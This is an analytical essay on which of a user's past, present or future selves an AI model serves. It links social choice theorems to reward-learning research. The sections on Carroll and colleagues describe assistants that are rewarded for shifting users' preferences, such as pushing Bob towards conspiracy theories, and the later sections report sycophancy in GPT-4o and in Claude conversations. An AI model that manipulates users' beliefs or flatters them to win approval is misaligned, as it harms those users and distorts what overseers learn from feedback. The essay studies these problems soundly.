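Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. If the members of a group discount the future at different but constant rates, and the group respects every unanimous preference, then it can be time-consistent only if it always follows the same member. Weighted averages make the group present-biased, or less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones. Majority voting also fails, because unless the available plans are very limited, it produces cycles in which plan A beats B, B beats C, and C beats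 A. The member with middling patience does not settle every vote.

They also ran laboratory experiments in which one person chose rewards for several others with different discount factors. About three-quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. Just under a third chose as if they wanted only the highest total payoff, while the others also seemed to care about inequality. This suggests that people who decide for a group tend to combine its members' preferences, even when that makes their choices inconsistent. The experiments don't show that the planners would do the same for their own later selves, or that they would stand by their choices if someone pointed out the inconsistency.

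The theoretical result carries over to a single life more easily than the laboratory findings do, because it applies to small groups and the example needs only three days. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person may be combining several motives with different degrees of patience. The same arithmetic applies if an assistant averages the utilities of a spendthrift self of twenty-five and a thrifty self of forty-five, and applies both discount factors from the day of each decision. The assistant will then keep planning to save next month while spending this month.

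The assistant could avoid this by continuing to discount from the day it made the plan. It would then keep to its plan, but each passing day would multiply the impatient self's influence by 0.5 and the patient self's by 0.8. The patient self would count 1.6 times as much as the impatient self after one day and about 110 times as much after ten days, which would put the patient self almost completely in charge.

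A dictator avoids the problem only if its patience doesn't change. If the present self is impatient this year and patient next year, an assistant that obeys it will also abandon its plans. The final-self rule is safer in this respect, because the same self judges every plan.

### An endless line of generations

Economists have also studied Arrow's theorem for a whole society over time, where the voters are an endless succession of generations. Arrow's proof requires a finite number of voters. With infinitely many, some rules meet all his conditions, although nobody can write one down explicitly.

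*Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2010) describes a condition about time, called stationarity, that John Ferejohn and Talbot Page added to Arrow's in 1978. If two programmes for all future generations begin the same way, stationarity requires that their ranking stay the same when we remove the first period from both and move everything else forward by one. Ferejohn and Page proved that any rule satisfying stationarity and Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship makes the first generation a dictator, but they didn't know whether any such rule existed.

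In 1980, Edward Packel proved that no rule can rank every pair of programmes while satisfying weak Pareto, stationarity and unrestricted domain, which allows generations to have any preferences. Even a dictatorship of the first generation fails to meet all four conditions. His proof uses neither independence nor transitivity, so giving up independence, as Borda scoring does, wouldn't help. Bossert and Suzumura showed that the impossibility remains even if the rule may leave some pairs unranked.

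They think stationarity is part of the problem, because it removes what happens to the first generation but still counts that generation's preferences, so they propose removing both. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period, and that society is indifferent whenever every generation is. Together with weak Pareto and independence, these conditions leave exactly one rule, which they call the chronological dictatorship. The first generation decides, the second breaks its ties, the third breaks any that remain, and so on. It is an endless version of the rule under which the dieter's present self decides and her later self breaks ties.

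Very little of this applies to one finite life. A user has a finite number of selves, so Arrow's conditions lead to a dictator without any condition about time. Stationarity could at most add a reason for choosing one dictator over another, and it would have to compare rules for lives of different lengths, because removing the first year of a finite life leaves a shorter one.

Even the revised condition wouldn't single out the first self. Suppose each self cares only about its own year, the final self decides, and the earlier selves break ties, starting with the latest. If two plans have the same first year, the first self is indifferent between them. Removing that year and that self leaves everyone else's preferences as they were, and the final self still decides, so the rule passes. The theorem about generations excludes this kind of rule only because an endless line of generations has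 no final member, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer the initial-self rule to the final-self rule.

### Dictatorships of the present and the future

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky used "dictatorship" more broadly in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996). She was ranking infinite streams of utility, with one number per generation. A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some date after which no change to either stream could reverse the ranking. It is a dictatorship of the future if changing the utilities of a finite number of early generations could never reverse the ranking.

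Adding up discounted utilities is a dictatorship of the present in this sense, although no single generation is a dictator in Arrow's. Later generations eventually count for so little that they can't affect the comparison. Judging a stream only by the level at which it finally settles is a dictatorship of the future. Chichilnisky excluded both with a criterion that combines them. For streams u₁, u₂, … that settle at some level, a simple version is

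W(u) = θ(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …) + (1 − θ) lim uₜ,

where δ is the discount factor, lim uₜ is the level at which the stream settles, and θ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and θ is one half. A stream with a utility of 1 for fifty generations and 0 for every generation after that scores about 0.497. With the two utilities swapped, the stream scores about 0.503, so the second stream narrowly wins. The first stream would win by 0.995 to 0.005 on discounting alone and lose by 1 to 0 on the final level alone.

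Chichilnisky's definitions are useful only when the stream is infinite. If a user lives for eighty years, no change after year eighty can affect any comparison, so every criterion counts as a dictatorship of the present. We can adapt the formula to a finite life by treating the level at which the stream settles as the final self's utility. The result is a weighted average that gives the final self a share of at least 1 − θ, however heavily the assistant discounts the future. Chichilnisky's conditions require that share to be greater than zero, but a designer still has to choose its size.

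## Which self current assistants are trained to serve

Developers train assistants by reinforcement learning, and rarely write down a deference rule and choose its weights. During training, the assistant tries out responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and highly rewarded responses become more likely. Which of a user's selves the assistant serves depends on who supplies the reward and when.

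*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model for working out which self an assistant is trained to serve. Standard training methods assume that a user's reward function never changes, but in this model it can, and the assistant can change it. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. Her final self approves, though her initial self might have been horrified.

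### A model in which the user's reward function changes

At each step t of the model, the user is in a cognitive state θ_t, which includes anything that affects how she judges the assistant, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The assistant's action can change both the world and her cognitive state. Each cognitive state θ has a reward function R_θ that scores every possible step. A cognitive state therefore serves as a self, and its scores are that self's utilities.

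A self can score steps that happen while the user is in a different state. Someone sober can judge how the assistant should treat her when she is drunk, and she may judge it differently when drunk. Each step then has several scores, so the designer must decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. Each is an objective for choosing a policy, which is a plan for what the assistant does in every situation. In the table, θ₀ is the user's initial state and θ_H is her state after the last step.

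| Objective | What the assistant aims for | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The highest total when R_θ₀ scores every step | The initial self |
| Final reward | The highest total when R_θ_H scores every step | The final self |
| Privileged reward | The highest total when one chosen function scores every step | The self the designer chose |
| Myopic reward | The highest score from the current self for the next step alone | A new self at each moment |
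| Real-time reward | The highest total when each self scores its own step | No single self |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest total when the selves the user would have had without the assistant score the steps | No single self, unless she would have stayed the same |
| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward without changing how her cognitive states would have developed | No single self, and the assistant may not influence her |
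| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no self scores below inaction | No single self, but each can veto |

Myopic reward is narrower than the present-self rule because it counts only the present self's opinion of the next step. Privileged reward becomes the idealised-self rule if the designer chooses the user's idealised self.

Real-time reward counts each self's judgment only for the time it lives through. Because it ignores what each self thinks about the other times, it can override all of them at once. Suppose a user's first self gives 5 points to a step where the assistant leaves her alone and 0 to a step where it influences her. Influence produces a second self, who gives these steps 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone at every step. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25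 = 45. The assistant therefore influences her because the second self uses bigger numbers, and the rule fails weak Pareto.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the assistant does nothing and −100 to a step in which it shows him the theories. Influenced Bob, the conspiracy theorist, gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing the theories. Each version of Bob would apply his scores to every step, including those in which Bob is in the other state.

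The table gives the totals if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Policy | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Real-time reward | Always influence | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Final reward | Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Final reward | Always influence | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Do nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Always influence | −100 | −200 | −300 |

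Under real-time reward, the first influencing step loses 100 points and each later one earns 100, so influencing Bob yields more reward than leaving him alone once the assistant plans more than two steps ahead. Under final reward, influence yields more even over a single step. Bob endorses whichever policy the assistant follows, because natural Bob prefers to be left alone and influenced Bob prefers the conspiracy theories. Final reward ranks the policies by how enthusiastic the resulting Bob is, which is 100 for influenced Bob and 10 for natural Bob, so it rewards an assistant for making the user easy to please.

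Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts out uninfluenced. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he lost interest, it would draw him back in, because his initial preferences still determine the reward. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob what he wants again every few months might not end the lock-in, since by then he would say he wanted more of the same.

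Myopic reward leaves natural Bob alone and keeps influenced Bob supplied. Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all leave him alone.

Under real-time reward, the scores can settle the dispute between natural Bob and influenced Bob only if they already measure both versions of him on one scale. If natural Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should give it −10,000, which would outweigh many later steps at 100. But Carroll and colleagues argue that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to win the decision back, and natural Bob could respond again, without end.

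A second example uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her assistant can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she is full of energy and wants the assistant to nudge her even when she will be tired and object. Many people who think Bob's assistant should leave him alone would think Diana's should nudge her. Since the scores are the same in both cases, no calculation from them alone can give both answers. A designer who wants to treat the cases differently needs other information, such as how each new preference came about.

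### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can still give the assistant a reason to change the user, even though the assistant gains nothing from what her later selves think. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he did become a poet, he would hate it.

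Under initial reward, the assistant gets Derek to start writing and keep writing, because the ambitious Derek scores every step. The Derek who lives as a poet gives each of those steps −10. The assistant influences Derek as a side effect of giving his initial self what it wants. In an example like this, the later self could be made arbitrarily unhappy without changing what initial reward recommends.

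Final reward does no better, because the best policy under it is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop. He then goes back to admiring poets, and his final self rates highly the years he hated as a poet. Natural-shifts reward also makes him a poet, since without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be one. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone, though it does badly with Bob.

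### Looking less far ahead

If long-term planning gives an assistant an incentive to influence the user, a designer might stop it from planning. Carroll and colleagues prove that such an incentive can arise with a user who has two possible reward functions and can't change back after being influenced. If her average long-run score after being influenced is higher than the best average available without influence, real-time reward favours influencing her whenever the assistant plans far enough ahead.

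Short horizons also cause problems. A system that optimizes only for the next step recommends clickbait because it earns a high rating today, even though it makes users lose trust in the system's recommendations. Planning further ahead avoids this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. The prediction in a system like this covers what happens after each choice, even though the system seems to make one choice at a time. If developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, it moves towards the choices a long-term planner would make, at least when its predictions are accurate and users' behaviour stays stable.

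### Why ParetoUD so often means doing nothing

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if every self gives it at least as high an expected total as the policy of never acting:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every cognitive state θ the user could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. None of the other seven objectives guarantees that every self does at least as well as it would without the assistant.

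ParetoUD does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career he chooses, he will later think it was the better choice, but all his selves agree that staying stuck is worst. So the assistant may encourage either career, and it doesn't have to put the cook's scores and the teacher's on one scale. But ParetoUD doesn't rank the two careers, so something else has to decide between them.

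Agreement like this is rare. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the nudge. Derek's assistant leaves him alone because the unhappy poet would object. Even a self that never exists has a veto if the assistant could bring it about. For example, if natural Bob would enjoy seeing a conspiracy theory debunked, but the conspiracy theorist he might have become would score this below silence, the assistant has to stay silent. No self is a dictator, because no self can get something just by wanting it, but the assistant does very little for any of them.

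The rule also depends on what counts as inaction, which isn't always clear for a system that people already use every day. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Matching training methods to objectives

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues also worked out which objective each common training method most resembles. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots at the time. Annotators compare pairs of replies, developers train a second model to predict which replies annotators will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that this preference model scores highly.

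| Training method | Objective it most resembles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on clicks, for recommender systems | Real-time reward | Each click records what the user wants at that moment |
| Recommending whatever the user will probably click on next | Myopic reward | Only the next click counts |
| Human feedback, counting each word or part of a word as a step | Final reward | The annotator judges after reading the whole reply |
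| Human feedback, counting each reply as a step | Myopic reward | Training considers only the next reply |
| Learning a user's wishes once, then planning long conversations | Initial reward | Her wishes at the start score everything that follows |

Human feedback appears twice because its classification depends on what counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues present the matches as approximate. They assume, for example, that the system can tell which cognitive state a person is in, and that people in the same state change in the same way. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes judgments that different people made in different moods, and it may not match anything any one person has ever wanted.

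The annotator is usually not the user, which matters more for the question of authority. When annotators prefer confident replies, training rewards confidence, and the user may have no say, now or later. Any pressure to flatter is then pressure to flatter annotators, though the assistant can end up flattering users too. Carroll and colleagues cite 2023 work by Siththaranjan and others showing that, under certain assumptions, this way of combining many people's feedback is equivalent to Borda scoring, which here makes the annotators the voters rather than the user's selves.

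*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that developers now often add synthetic training data generated from a written specification or "constitution" for the model's behaviour. Human feedback still plays a central role, and most of it records short-term preferences.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The Model Spec score is the closest to privileged reward, but its standard comes from the developer and need not match what any of the user's selves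 wants.

Carroll and colleagues also imagined training a chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give during a conversation, though they didn't know this to be common practice. Training it to maximise the total of these ratings would optimise real-time reward, whereas training it only on ratings of the finished conversation would optimise final reward. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in April 2025, but it describes ratings of single responses, so the result was probably closer to myopic reward.

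### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

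The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user has written a furious message to her sister and asks the assistant whether to send it. A flattering reply would score 0.9 on users' ratings and 0.5 on the main signal. A candid one would score 0.7 and 0.8. If users' ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

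0.2w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.6.

At 50 per cent the assistant is candid, and at 70 per cent it tells her to press send.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI gave a similar explanation: "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

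The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the rewards used in training can conflict with a published policy. The episode is weaker evidence about users' later selves, because OpenAI gives no figures for how many users came to regret what the model had encouraged them to do. Its account shows that users' momentary approval diverged from the considered judgment of OpenAI's staff, which may differ from the view users would take a month later.

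### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked directly for signs of regret in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest, so that no researcher had to read users' messages. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

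The ratings covered three ways an assistant might disempower someone. It could distort her beliefs about reality, replace her judgments of value with its own, or lead her to act against her values. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. By values they mean deep principles that a person has to discover for herself, as opposed to passing preferences. Their standard is therefore closer to the idealised-self rule than to a rule that serves the self at a particular time, and as with the idealised-self rule, nobody can directly observe what it requires in practice.

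Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential for any of the problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

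In some conversations, people said what had happened next. There were signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations that users had acted against their values, typically by sending a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The study's illustrative phrases include "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't go back to the same conversation to say so.

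To find out what users approved of, Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025.

| Interactions | Share of thumbs-up ratings, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made judgments or acted against her values | Much lower |

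The last row is partly reassuring, because a rating can reflect regret that the user feels before giving it. Developers who train on ratings will miss regret that comes later, as it would for most house moves and resignations.

The row about false beliefs is a problem for the final-self rule as well as myopic training. Some of these users ended relationships or lost money because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. If they had been asked again later, they might simply have approved again. Like influenced Bob, they were judging the assistant by beliefs it had helped to give them.

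The study can't show that users preferred the risky replies because they were risky. Ratings apply to whole conversations, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. The rate of potential harm in rated interactions rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because of new models, different users or people growing more willing to confide in Claude.

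Experiments can separate cause and effect better. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng and others (2025) on real conflicts between people, in which talking to a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found clear long-term benefits to users' psychological health or well-being. The trials don't show that users regretted the conversations, but they are a reason not to treat continued use as proof of benefit.

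### What a preference model rewards

The thumbs ratings suggest that training on raw user feedback would make assistants more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested whether training with a standard preference model would do the same. They generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies then chose the best one from larger and larger samples. Choosing from a larger sample imitates stronger training.

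The proportion of disempowering replies barely changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated one preference model that always avoided such replies and another that always chose them. The standard model behaved like neither, and it didn't correct the problem or make it worse, as users' ratings might have done. But the prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes treating two replies with the same advice differently because only one added "but you know best", so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

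### Auditing an assistant

A designer can find out which self an assistant serves by asking whose judgment the developers recorded for its training, when they recorded it, whether the assistant could have shaped it, and whether another self's judgment can ever override it. The table gives the first three answers for some common sources of feedback.

| Source | Whose judgment | When | Could the assistant have shaped it? |
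|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating on a reply | The user's | Just after reading it | Yes, for instance by flattering her |
| Annotator's comparison | A stranger's | After reading both replies | Yes, by appealing to annotators |
| Rating of a whole conversation | The user's | When it ends | Yes, and it had longer to do so |
| Survey a month later | A later self's | After she has lived with the result | Yes, if it changed her beliefs or wishes |
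| Standing instruction | An earlier self's | Before the conversation | Only in earlier conversations |

Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that takes account of long-term outcomes, which a monthly survey could help measure. But if the survey asked only whether users were glad of what the assistant did, influenced Bob would have given his assistant the top score. A better design assigns users at random to two versions of the assistant. After a month, the developer describes to each group how both versions would have handled its requests, and asks which it would have wanted. If each group favours the version it used, both versions are self-endorsed and the developer can't use the survey to choose between them. If both groups favour the same version, the assistant's influence is a less likely explanation for their preference.

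The fourth question calls for applying the dictator test to the trained assistant. A tester can write simulated users whose earlier instructions, present requests and later reviews conflict, then swap the preferences, so that in one case the earlier self wants an angry message held until morning and the present self wants to send it, while in another the earlier self wants every message sent at once and the present self wants to wait. If the assistant does what the present self asks in both cases, the tester should weaken the present preference, strengthen the opposing ones, and see whether the assistant's answer ever changes. An assistant trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has little reason to change its answer, because the other selves can affect its rewards only if the user already cares about them when she gives the rating.

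The same question arises when a company decides whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update despite expert testers' doubts, because users who had just tried it approved of it. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over such doubts even when users' ratings are good. This lets OpenAI's staff overrule users' immediate approval, but the users' later selves still have no part in the decision.
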